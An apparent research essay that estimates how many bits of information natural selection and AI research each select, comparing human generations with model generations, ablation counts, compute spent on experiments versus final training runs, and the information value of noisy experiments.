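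Evolution may never have reached this high limit. Hledík and colleagues calculate that a population of 10,000, with a selection cost of only 0.03 bits devoted to new information, could acquire 600 million bits in about a million generations, a tenth of the human genome's capacity. They add that this is "unlikely to have happened". Some selection was probably strong, and so had a high cost, and changing conditions would have reversed earlier gains.

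### Since the split from chimpanzees

Human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 7 million years ago, or 280,000 generations at 25 years each. At 1 bit per generation, selection has supplied 280,000 bits since then, or 35 kilobytes. Peck and Waxman equate 49 megabytes with the text of about 80 average English books, so 35 kilobytes is about a seventeenth of one book.

| Assumption | Bits per generation | Total since the split |
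|---|---|---|
| Worden's illustrative share for the brain | 0.1 | 3.5 kilobytes |
| Kimura's rate | 0.29 | 10 kilobytes |
| Classic limit for mammals | 1 | 35 kilobytes |
| Favorable example from Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 21 megabytes |

MacKay's rule gives no useful figure here. It allows about 10,000 bits per generation for a genome with 10⁸ bits that matter, the number Worden uses for humans. At that rate, every position would be right within a few tens of thousands of generations, and selection could add no more information after that.

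Comparing human and chimpanzee DNA gives a rough check on the highest figure, 21 megabytes. The two are around 95% similar, according to LessWrong's summary, and the other 5% is 150 million bases. If half of the changes happened on the human side, they could hold at most 150 million bits at two bits per base, or about 19 megabytes, and only if selection had chosen every one. Selection is detectable in less than 15% of the human genome, according to Hledík and colleagues, so most of the differences probably arose by chance. The true figure should therefore be well below 21 megabytes, though it could still be many times 35 kilobytes if weak selection on many genes contributed much of the information. Tens of kilobytes is a reasonable working estimate for what selection added, but the true amount could be perhaps ten times lower or considerably more than ten times higher.

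These totals cover only what is new since the split, and humans inherited most of their design from before it. Worden estimates that the brain's design contains at most 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, based on 100 million generations of animals with brains and a tenth of a bit per generation. Human brains have expanded rapidly for only the last 2 million years, less than 1% of that history, so at most a few percent of the design is unique to humans. Worden concludes that we mainly have more of the same circuits. But a few bits can have a large effect. For example, a mutation that makes a brain grow for longer might change only a single letter of DNA.

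Worden's numbers do not support his argument against one theory of language. Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and colleagues proposed that the ability to combine words into ever larger phrases appeared in a single step less than 200,000 years ago. Worden supposes that this step would have taken 24 bits of new brain design, and that one of about 2¹³ people had to acquire them by luck. The chance of that is 2¹³ × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹¹, and he rejects the theory because he thinks events with a probability below one in a billion can be dismissed. But 2⁻¹¹ is one in 2,048, far above that threshold. If each generation has an independent chance, the event is likely to happen at least once in the roughly 8,000 generations that 200,000 years contain. The theory may be wrong for other reasons, but this calculation does not rule it out.

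### What selection did and did not design

Natural selection did nearly all the designing of the parts of a human that do not have to be learned. Mutation and chance do not favor useful traits, so only selection explains why a newborn's eyes have lenses that focus, why a lack of food makes people hungry, or why pain follows injury. Aaronson's point calls for one qualification, which is that much of the DNA behind these traits arose through copying and accident, and selection kept what worked without choosing each letter. Selection still designed the traits in the sense that random DNA of the same length would not have built an eye.

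Adults learn what they know from experience rather than inheriting it. A baby born to Japanese parents and adopted in France grows up speaking French as well as any other French child, so the words and grammar of French cannot be in the genes. The same is true of arithmetic, the rules of chess and the way to the station. Drives are partly innate and partly learned. For example, people are born with hunger but come to like particular dishes through experience.

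Learning can supply much more information than selection because it doesn't require deaths. *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization* (Krakauer, 2011) shows that for selection to find the best of n types of organism, gaining log n of information, about n types must disappear. A brain can discard false hypotheses while the animal stays alive. A child who touches a hot stove learns within a second to avoid it, whereas selection would need many burned children and many generations to produce the same aversion. But according to Krakauer, learned behaviour cannot become more complex than the reward signals that train it. People can also pass on what they learn through culture, without waiting for genes to change.

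## Counting model generations, training runs and ablations

Human ancestors have gone through about 280,000 generations since they split from chimpanzees, while OpenAI and Anthropic have each gone through about ten generations of models. Each generation of models involves many smaller training runs, so researchers have run far more tests than there are generations. Companies announce their models but rarely list their experiments, so outsiders can count the generations to within a factor of two but can only guess at the order of magnitude of the number of experiments inside a leading company.

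### Model generations

A model generation is a newly pretrained model that replaces its predecessor. Many releases aren't new generations, because a company can post-train the same base model again and give the result a new name. Version numbers are a poor guide to which releases are new generations. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a talk by OpenAI staff, the company once treated each whole number in the GPT series as a hundredfold step. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, by OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5.2 was barely better at predicting text than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier.

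Those measurements are more useful than the names. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own curve in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The loss is the one described earlier, but with natural logarithms instead of base 2, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. OpenAI computes it on code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of the training data.

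Pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later, so two releases built on the same base should have nearly the same loss, even if they perform very differently. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, includes several groups of models with nearly equal losses. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of 0.904, and o3 has 0.902, yet their scores on a composite of capability tests were 127, 142.5 and 149. The three very probably share a base. GPT-4.5 scored only 137 on the same tests, but its loss of 0.876 shows that it was pretrained separately. At Anthropic, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279.

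If we group releases this way and add the well-known models for which these sources give no loss, we get about ten bases for each company. The two companies' losses are on different scales, so only losses in the same column are comparable.

| OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | Claude 1 (2023), loss 0.313 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Claude 2 (2023) |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Claude 3 Opus (2024), 0.295 |
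| GPT-3.5 (2022) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), with 3.6 and 3.7, 0.279 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Claude 4 (2025) |
| GPT-4o (2024), with o1 and o3, loss 0.90 | Mythos Preview (April 2026), probably with Fable 5 and 5.1, 0.25 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025), 0.876 | Opus 5.5 (September 2026), 0.243 |
| "Spud" (about March 2026) | Fable 5.2 (2026), 0.237 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), 0.761 | Unreleased model (September 2026), 0.231 |
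| Unreleased model (November 2026), 0.732 | Unreleased model (November 2026), 0.225 |

Either column could be wrong by several entries. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, says OpenAI's data cover 13 models. If each had its own base, the total with GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 would be 16. The GPT-5 series is the hardest to sort out. Mowshowitz sees pretraining improve again from GPT-5.3 onwards. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum comment based on public information, instead connects the change to a base called Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Mowshowitz and gw could be describing one base or two.

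The losses are also imperfect evidence. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The company also concedes that its test set is small. A team can also refresh an old base model with newer data without changing its design, which falls somewhere between an update and a new generation.

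One unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's, so it may have been an early version of the same base. The table leaves it out for that reason. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another forum commenter reasons the same way about a METR chart. Two unreleased Anthropic models on that chart have the same dates as public ones and score within 1.7 points of them, which is about three weeks of progress at the current rate. The commenter thinks each pair is two saved stages of one pretrained model.

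Companies also train a generation in several sizes. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 entered post-training together, according to 机器之心, and their base models range from small to large. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 therefore belong to the same generation, and strictly speaking Anthropic's column contains nine successive generations. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion weights.

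OpenAI's ten base models between June 2018 and November 2026 average about one every eleven months. The pace has recently been faster, with gw putting Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra five or six months apart. Outside estimates cited by gw are that the largest runs last three or four months, so a company that trained one model after another without a break would train three or four generations a year. Runs can overlap, but then the later one starts before anyone has seen the results of the earlier one.

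### Large training runs

Counting releases across the industry has the same problem as counting them at one company. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists four reasoning models that set records on its capability index between September 2024 and April 2025: o1-mini, o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Two of them appear to share the GPT-4o base. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran one version of its analysis on mainline numbered releases only, without minor variants. It also corrected for the fact that more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

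Counting models by training compute avoids the naming problem. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models that it believed had each taken over 10²⁵ operations to train, the scale of GPT-4. GPT-4 was the first of them, released 27 months earlier. At the same average pace, the total would reach about 50 by the end of 2026, or more if computing capacity grew faster.

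This count leaves out models that companies train and never announce, of which Anthropic had three in the second half of 2026 alone. It also leaves out failed runs and runs that fall below the threshold because training recipes have become more efficient. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders tend to overestimate the number of operations. About a hundred large runs for the whole industry is a fair estimate, though the true number could be two or three times that.

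### Experiments in open projects

A few open projects have published enough about their small runs for outsiders to count them. Hugging Face's training playbook, the source of the standard one-billion-weight ablation described earlier, reports more than 100 ablations in the development of SmolLM3. The team spent 20 days on pretraining ablations and 10 on midtraining ablations. They settled dozens of questions about the architecture, data and optimizer this way, usually with a handful of runs for each.

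Other projects have spent far more runs on a single question. Magnusson and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, wanted to know whether small models can show which training data is best for a larger one. They took 25 bodies of text that differed in source and filtering. On each they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, and repeated every combination with three random starting points:

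25 × 14 × 3 = 1,050 models

Models with 150 million weights ranked pairs of datasets in the same order as the billion-weight models about 80% of the time. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so a team that relied on the small runs would choose the worse dataset in roughly 60 of them. Methods that fitted a curve through several model sizes and extrapolated it did no better for the same compute.

The largest of these studies concerned just two settings. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 3,700 models, mostly of a billion weights or fewer, on a total of some 100 trillion tokens. For each combination of model size and amount of data, they tried a grid of learning rates and batch sizes and recorded which pair gave the lowest loss. The best values followed a simple rule, which they call the Step Law:

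learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^(0.307)

batch size = 0.58 × D^(0.571)

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and batch size is measured in tokens. For a model with a billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, the rule gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of about 1.1 million tokens. The settings it predicted gave a loss within a tenth of a percent of the lowest found by the exhaustive search. Anyone can use the rule without repeating that search.

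The number of runs therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many decisions researchers made. SmolLM3's hundred or so ablations changed more of a recipe than the 3,700 runs behind the Step Law did. Many of those runs helped measure how flat the loss is near its minimum, which is useful but doesn't determine which setting to use.

The Allen Institute's report on Olmo 3 describes experiments of several sizes. To choose the proportions of its pretraining data, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, each model with 30 million weights and trained on 3 billion tokens. For midtraining, it tested individual datasets by training a partly trained model on 10 billion more tokens, half from the new dataset and half from the web. The team then combined the datasets that helped and tested the mixture by training on 100 billion tokens. The combined test matters because two datasets that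 each help on their own may teach the same thing, or one may crowd out the other.

### How ideas move from small runs to large ones

Leading companies appear to screen ideas in much the same way, with many small runs, fewer medium ones and a single large one. This is because a team has enough compute to test a thousand ideas only if it tests nearly all of them at small scale. For example, if a team sets aside a tenth of the compute of its final run for each stage of testing, that is enough for 1,000 experiments at one ten-thousandth of the final run's compute, 30 at one three-hundredth, or one at one-tenth.

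Results from small models are useful only if they carry over to full size, and for some quantities they do so very well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Meta chose the size of its largest Llama 3 model in a similar way, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It trained models with between 40 million and 16 billion weights, found the best size for each of several compute budgets, and extended the trend. This gave a size of 402 billion weights, and Meta built a model with 405 billion. The final run used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of these experiments.

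Both examples concern loss, which changes smoothly with scale. Comparing two recipes is harder because the difference between them may be smaller than the noise, or may reverse as models grow. DataDecide's error rate of one in five came from predicting across a less than sevenfold increase in model size. The medium runs exist to catch such errors, but a company can run only a few, so it has to discard most ideas after one small test. Some good ideas must be lost this way, and nobody knows how many, because teams rarely run a full-size test of an idea that failed a small one.

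AI assistance is now changing how many ideas researchers start testing. METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

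A few staff remarks have circulated at third hand. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model, quotes one researcher as saying that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another said AI lets people run many more experiments at the same time, and a third felt limited by ideas and compute, but no longer by code. None of them gave a count, and a handful of interviews would be weak evidence even with the full report to hand.

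If writing code is no longer what holds researchers back, running the experiments soon will be. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes this point with a formula borrowed from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labor here includes work done by AI. By this formula, ten times as much labor with the same compute gives only 3.5 times the progress, though the exponents are rough estimates. Progress grows less than labor because, with ten times as many ideas, each idea gets a tenth of the compute. Researchers must then either run smaller experiments, which mislead more often, or leave most of the ideas untested. The number of experiments therefore rises faster than what researchers learn from them.

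Leading companies don't publish how many experiments they run. If one employs 500 researchers who each complete two small experiments a week, that makes about 50,000 a year, more than ten times as many as in the Step Law study. Both inputs are guesses, and people would disagree about what to count. Anthropic, for instance, runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, according to 机器之心. An environment is a set of tasks with a way to score them, and each one involves choices about rewards that may never be tested in a separate ablation. A range of 10,000 to 100,000 experiments a year seems reasonable, and heavy use of AI agents could push it higher.

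### Comparison with human ancestry

For the human side, we need to count individuals as well as generations. Geneticists often put the long-term breeding population of our ancestors at around 10,000. Over the 280,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees, that makes 2.8 billion breeders, and the number of births was higher because many children died young. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born, most of them within the last 10,000 years. Natural selection has therefore acted on billions of individuals, and perhaps more than a hundred billion.

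The gap is much smaller per generation. A company that runs tens of thousands of experiments between one model and the next tests about as many variants as there were breeding adults in an ancestral human generation. But each human ancestor was a full-sized trial of a whole genome, while an ablation tests one change to a recipe on a model that may cost thousands of times less to train than the final one. A model generation has only a few full-sized trials, roughly one for each size of model the company trains.

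Counting only finished models also understates how often researchers revise a recipe, since every successful ablation changes the baseline. If each ablation takes a day and a half, researchers can run about 120 successive rounds in six months. Ten model generations would then include on the order of 1,000 successive revisions, still nearly 300 times fewer than the human generations since the split.

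| What is counted | Order of magnitude | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| Model generations at one leading company | 10 | Within a factor of two |
| Large pretraining runs, whole industry | 100 | Within a factor of about three |
| Small experiments in one open project | 100 to 4,000 | Published figures |
| Small experiments at one leading company, per year | 10,000 to 100,000 | A guess |
| Human generations since the split from chimpanzees | 300,000 | Depends on the date of the split and the length of a generation |
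| Generations of ancestors with brains | 100 million | Worden's rough estimate |
| Individuals born since the split from chimpanzees | 10⁹ to 10¹¹ | Depends on past population sizes |

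## How compute is divided between experiments and final training runs

A company's tens of thousands of small experiments could use far less compute than its few final training runs, or far more. Evolution has a similar split between learning that is lost and learning that is passed on, because each generation learns an enormous amount and then dies.

### Learning steps per generation

Quintin Pope put numbers on the human case in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, then

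2 per second × 20 years ≈ 1.2 billion updates

take place in one person for each step of natural selection. In other animals, on Pope's account, death then erases everything the brain learned, and only a slight shift in the species' genes remains. Humans save part of it through culture. Pope supposes that one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the common stock of knowledge. That still leaves 120,000 updates per generation, so he concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

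This assumes that one brain update is worth one step of evolution. Pope thinks a brain update is probably worth more, but he has no measurement of either, and the one part in 10,000 is also an assumption. The general conclusion is more certain than the exact figure. People went from the first farms to computers in about 12,000 years, or 480 generations. At the classic limit of 1 bit per generation, natural selection could have added at most 60 bytes in that time.

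The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit disputes the premise that other animals lose what they learn. In *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, he lists many ways animals pass things on without genes. Parents teach and the young imitate them, mothers pass on hormones and microbes, and beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another do so. These make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex, and Kulveit takes them as evidence of a high-capacity channel for imitation. If such channels were open long before humans, opening one cannot explain why human progress took off. Kulveit suggests that culture may instead have become a second evolutionary process, in which practices spread from brain to brain, and that this process led to the discovery of fire, language and the division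 of labor.

One commenter replied that without symbolic language, none of these channels can carry much general knowledge about the world. That is a reasonable point about quantity, but the commenter still concedes that the loss at death was never total. Kulveit's objection barely affects the 1.2 billion updates. It weakens Pope's explanation of the human takeoff more, because that explanation depends on humans being the first to escape a nearly complete loss.

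For an AI model, the matching number is the count of gradient steps in the final training run, which equals the number of training tokens divided by the batch size. Olmo 3 went through about 5.5 trillion tokens in pretraining. For a run of that length, the Step Law recommends a batch of about 11 million tokens, although the researchers who fitted the rule worked mostly with far smaller runs. This gives

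5.5 trillion ÷ 11 million = 500,000 steps

With a batch of 2 million tokens, the same run would take 2.75 million gradient steps. If each gradient step counts as one learning step, a human generation contains hundreds or thousands of times as many learning steps as a final training run. But each gradient step averages over millions of tokens, and if every token counts as a learning step, the model has about 4,600 times as many as the human.

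Step counts are more useful for showing how much learning has to happen before each result in the outer loop. By the same rule, a standard ablation on 45 billion tokens takes about 64,000 gradient steps, after which researchers learn whether their change helped. In natural selection, an animal's entire lifetime produces one result, which is whether it left offspring.

### Final runs as a share of research spending

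Pope argued that AI development has nothing like this imbalance. He doubted that OpenAI had used as much compute in total to tune GPT-4's architecture and training process as it used for the final run. He cited OpenAI's statement that extensive tuning was not feasible at that size, so it had developed methods that behaved predictably across scales and tested them on models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute.

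Small runs can add up: a thousand runs that each use a thousandth of the final run's compute together use as much as the final run. OpenAI has not published how many it did. Pope also cited research on meta-learning, in which one algorithm adjusts another. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more compute in its inner loop than in its outer loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's compute. This research is weak evidence of how a company divides its compute between experiments and final training runs.

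Spending figures from later years suggest the opposite. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on the final runs of their released models with their total spending on research and development (R&D) compute. Two of the companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese AI companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

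| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies did not report the cost of their final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated most of them from the number of operations:

cost = operations ÷ operations per chip-hour × price per chip-hour

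Chips don't sustain their theoretical top speed, so Denain and Wu assumed that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of it. They also assumed that an hour on one chip costs between $1.50 and $3. For example, a run of 10²⁴ operations, about the size of Olmo 3's pretraining, needs about 1.1 million chip-hours at 25% of top speed, which cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn assumptions to see how much the answer varied. They matched each period of spending with models released about a quarter later, because a company pays for a model's development before releasing it.

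Several of the inputs are uncertain. The article's main text estimates that reinforcement learning runs chips at 5% to 20% of their top speed, but its appendix gives a range of 1% to 10%. The lower range makes the same reinforcement learning two to five times as expensive. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models' final runs lowers the company's share to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo.

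OpenAI's figures come from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which relied on press reports of documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when figures for the last quarter were still projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. If it had counted $1 billion, the share for final runs would have been 12%.

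The largest final run in OpenAI's total was GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI assumed that it used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even with the highest values for the number of chips, the number of days and the hourly price, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, or about a quarter of the R&D budget, so most of the money went elsewhere.

A dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run, because experimenters leave chips idle while they wait between runs or track down errors. If OpenAI's other R&D used its chips half as efficiently as the final runs did, the final runs' share of operations would be about 18% instead of 9.6%. Their share would reach half only if the other work were more than nine times less efficient, which is hard to believe. For MiniMax, a factor of 3.4 would be enough, which is conceivable.

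Experiments received only part of the remaining money. Denain and Wu note that it also paid for synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. Outsiders do not know the proportions, but if just over a tenth of OpenAI's remainder went to experiments, they cost as much as the final runs.

Pope's guess about GPT-4 could still be right. OpenAI released that model in March 2023, and the 2024 spending went towards later ones such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. A company with a growing budget may well run more experiments for each final run than it used to. Pope was also talking about tuning a single model, which is much narrower than everything a company counts as R&D. Given these figures, though, his guess can't be extended to the industry as a whole. His larger argument requires only that AI development not repeat evolution's imbalance of about a billion to one, and OpenAI's other R&D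 cost about nine times as much as its final runs.

Comparing the three companies might show how many experiments a latecomer can avoid by copying. A company behind the leaders can learn what works from published papers and rivals' models, so it should need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction. According to Anthropic, it extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai is also behind the leaders, and its split between experiments and final training runs is close to OpenAI's. Estimates for only three companies, with wide margins of error, can't settle the question.

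### Anthropic's breakdown

The industry has grown so fast that figures from 2024 may no longer describe it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on cloud computing at $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports spending of nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Most of Anthropic's compute spending goes to R&D. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. R&D's share has since grown, with serving customers taking less than a third of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

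Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes statistics that AI companies could publish regularly. One is how they allocate their compute, which Anthropic considers among the easiest inputs to AI research for outsiders to verify (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). In the week of July 13 to 20, safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute and AI-driven R&D took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

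Neither percentage separates experiments from final runs. A single week would be a poor guide to that split anyway, because a large final run lasts for months and the result would depend on whether one was in progress. The stricter public reporting proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would not reveal the split either. Companies would publish how much compute goes into making models more capable, but experiments, data generation and training would be one category, which suits the proposal's purpose of verifying a slowdown.

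Anthropic cautioned that safety research's 6% share of compute does not represent its share of the company's effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Compute does not represent the effort spent on recipes either, since it leaves out the researchers' own thinking.

### What an experiment buys

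Even a perfectly accurate split would not measure how much the research loop shapes a model. An experiment is itself a run of gradient descent. The standard ablation, with a billion weights and 45 billion tokens, takes

6 × 10⁹ × 4.5 × 10¹⁰ = 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations

and gradient descent adjusts all billion weights along the way. The team compares the result with the baseline and then has no further use for those weights. What passes to the next recipe is a verdict, which is usually to keep the change or drop it. The compute is the price of that verdict.

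Two teams can make the same choice, with the same effect on their models, after spending very different amounts of compute on experiments. Suppose both settle on the same learning rate, one after 1,000 test runs and the other by copying it from a published paper. If their recipes are otherwise identical, their models will be equally good, yet experiments could account for most of the first team's compute and none of the second's. The Step Law, for example, came from 3,700 test runs that used about 18 times as many tokens as Olmo 3's pretraining, and it gives other teams a pair of formulas with five fitted numbers.

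Evolution tests genes over whole lifetimes. By Pope's count, an ancestral population of 10,000 breeding adults made about 10¹³ brain updates per generation, and at the classic limit selection gained about 1 bit of information from them. What people learned influenced selection by helping some of them survive and raise children, but it didn't change the genes they passed on.

AI developers keep the weights from a final run at least for a while, but they usually discard them when they pretrain a successor from scratch. Pope argues that this wastes little, because each leading model uses far more compute than the one before. If each final run uses ten times as much as the last, all the earlier runs together use only a ninth as much as the newest. The argument is weaker when growth is slower. If each run uses only twice as much as the last, the earlier runs together use nearly as much as the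 newest, and developers discard the results of about half the compute they have used on final runs.

Kulveit points to another loss, which occurs after training. If a user explains something new to GPT-4 and then opens a new chat, the model no longer has that information, whereas a person would remember it.

The split gives some indication of how much developers value experimental results. OpenAI could have put more of its $5 billion into bigger final runs, but it chose to spend most of the money on other R&D. One good reason is that an improvement to the training recipe can benefit every later model, while a final run produces only one.

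Some spending outside the final runs produces synthetic training data, which carries part of what one model learned to the next, whereas an experiment passes on only its result. The exchanges that MiniMax took from Claude can do the same between companies. The figures for all three companies combine the cost of producing synthetic data with the cost of experiments.

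## How many bits researchers select per model generation

A typical experiment provides much less than one bit of information. A leading company may run tens of thousands of experiments for each new model, but researchers probably use the results to select only a few hundred bits in total. The number depends on how many separate questions the experiments settle and how unexpected each answer is.

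### The most that an experiment can select

If researchers try N recipes and keep the best, they select at most log₂ N bits. DataDecide, by Magnusson and colleagues, trained 1,050 models to compare 25 bodies of text, but picking one of 25 takes about 4.6 bits. Searching 1,000 combinations of settings selects at most about 10 bits, and searching a million selects at most about 20.

An ablation of a single change answers a yes-or-no question, so it gives at most 1 bit. If researchers run 1,000 ablations on unrelated changes, they choose among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible recipes and can select up to 1,000 bits. Picking the single best of 1,000 runs selects only about 10 bits.

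Tuning hyperparameters mostly means choosing one setting from many candidates, and that choice may take few bits. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, drew settings at random and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the lowest achievable loss. The share was 7.9% for models with 4 million weights and 28.1% for models with 134 million. Reaching that target therefore takes log₂(1/0.079) = 3.7 bits for the smaller models and 1.8 bits for the larger ones, though a stricter target would take more.

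### Noise and predictable results

An ablation gives a full bit only if it is always right and researchers had no idea what to expect. Binary entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a yes-or-no question when the probability of "yes" is p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It equals 1 bit when p is one half and zero when the answer is certain. Suppose that half of all ideas help and that a test is right 80% of the time. Before the test, researchers have 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterwards they still have a 20% chance of being wrong, so H(0.2) = 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, and the test has supplied

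1 − H(0.2) = 0.28 bits

A team that runs 500 of these ablations gets about 140 bits.

Most ideas fail, however, and a predictable failure provides little information. If only 10% of ideas help, a researcher who rejected every idea without testing it would be right 90% of the time. The uncertainty before each test is then H(0.1) = 0.47 bits, so even a perfect test provides at most 0.47 bits on average.

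Both problems usually occur together. If a test has the same error rate e for good and bad ideas, and a fraction a of all tests give a favorable result, then

bits per test = H(a) − H(e)

If 10% of ideas are good and tests are 80% accurate, then 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones get favorable results. The fraction of tests with favorable results is therefore a = 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26, and each test provides H(0.26) − H(0.2) = 0.10 bits.

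| Bits from 500 ablations | Half of ideas help | A tenth of ideas help |
|---|---|---|
| Test is always right | 500 | 235 |
| Test is right 80% of the time | 140 | 50 |

In the last case, 50 of the 500 ideas help. Of those, 40 pass the tests, but so do 90 of the 450 that don't help, so most of the changes the team adopts are useless or harmful. If the team tested the 130 approved ideas again, and the errors in the second round were independent of those in the first, 32 good ideas and 18 bad ones would remain, and the total would rise to about 80 bits.

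### How few ideas help

Controlled comparisons support an estimate that roughly one in ten published ideas improves a model. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt about 50 variants of the Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. They trained each with roughly 220 million weights and found that most gave no meaningful improvement. In case faulty code was the reason, they asked the inventors of 12 of the techniques to check it, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

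Poor tuning was another possible explanation. Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one disappointing variant, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on the first attempt, and neither matched the ordinary Transformer.

The hit rate depends on what counts as success. About 15 of the variants reached a lower final loss than the baseline, but several of them used more weights or computation, and some of the margins were tiny. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of meaningful improvements in the older study at about five.

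Zhao and colleagues then repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes (20 counting the unmodified baseline) on models with 1.2 billion weights. To measure noise, they trained the baseline with three random seeds, numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the data. Six changes beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations. But testing 19 worthless changes at the usual 5% threshold gives a 62% chance of at least one false success. Only two of the 19 changes passed after a correction for this. At 3 billion weights, one of those two failed to train with any of the three seeds.

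The strict threshold probably rejected some good ideas too. Seven changes that beat the baseline at the smaller size completed training at the larger one, and all seven beat the baseline again, though only one had passed the threshold. All seven were compared with the same baseline run, which may have scored low by chance. But the gains were 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points, and the standard deviation between seeds at the smaller size was 0.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all seven gains. If they are all real, more than a third of the 19 changes help a little.

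Untested ideas probably do worse than published ones, because somebody has already found the published ones promising. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, let an AI agent modify the training code of a small language model for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a hit rate of 2.9%. Together, the 20 changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. At that hit rate, a perfect test of one change supplies 0.19 bits, so the 700 experiments selected at most about 130 bits.

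### How often tests mislead

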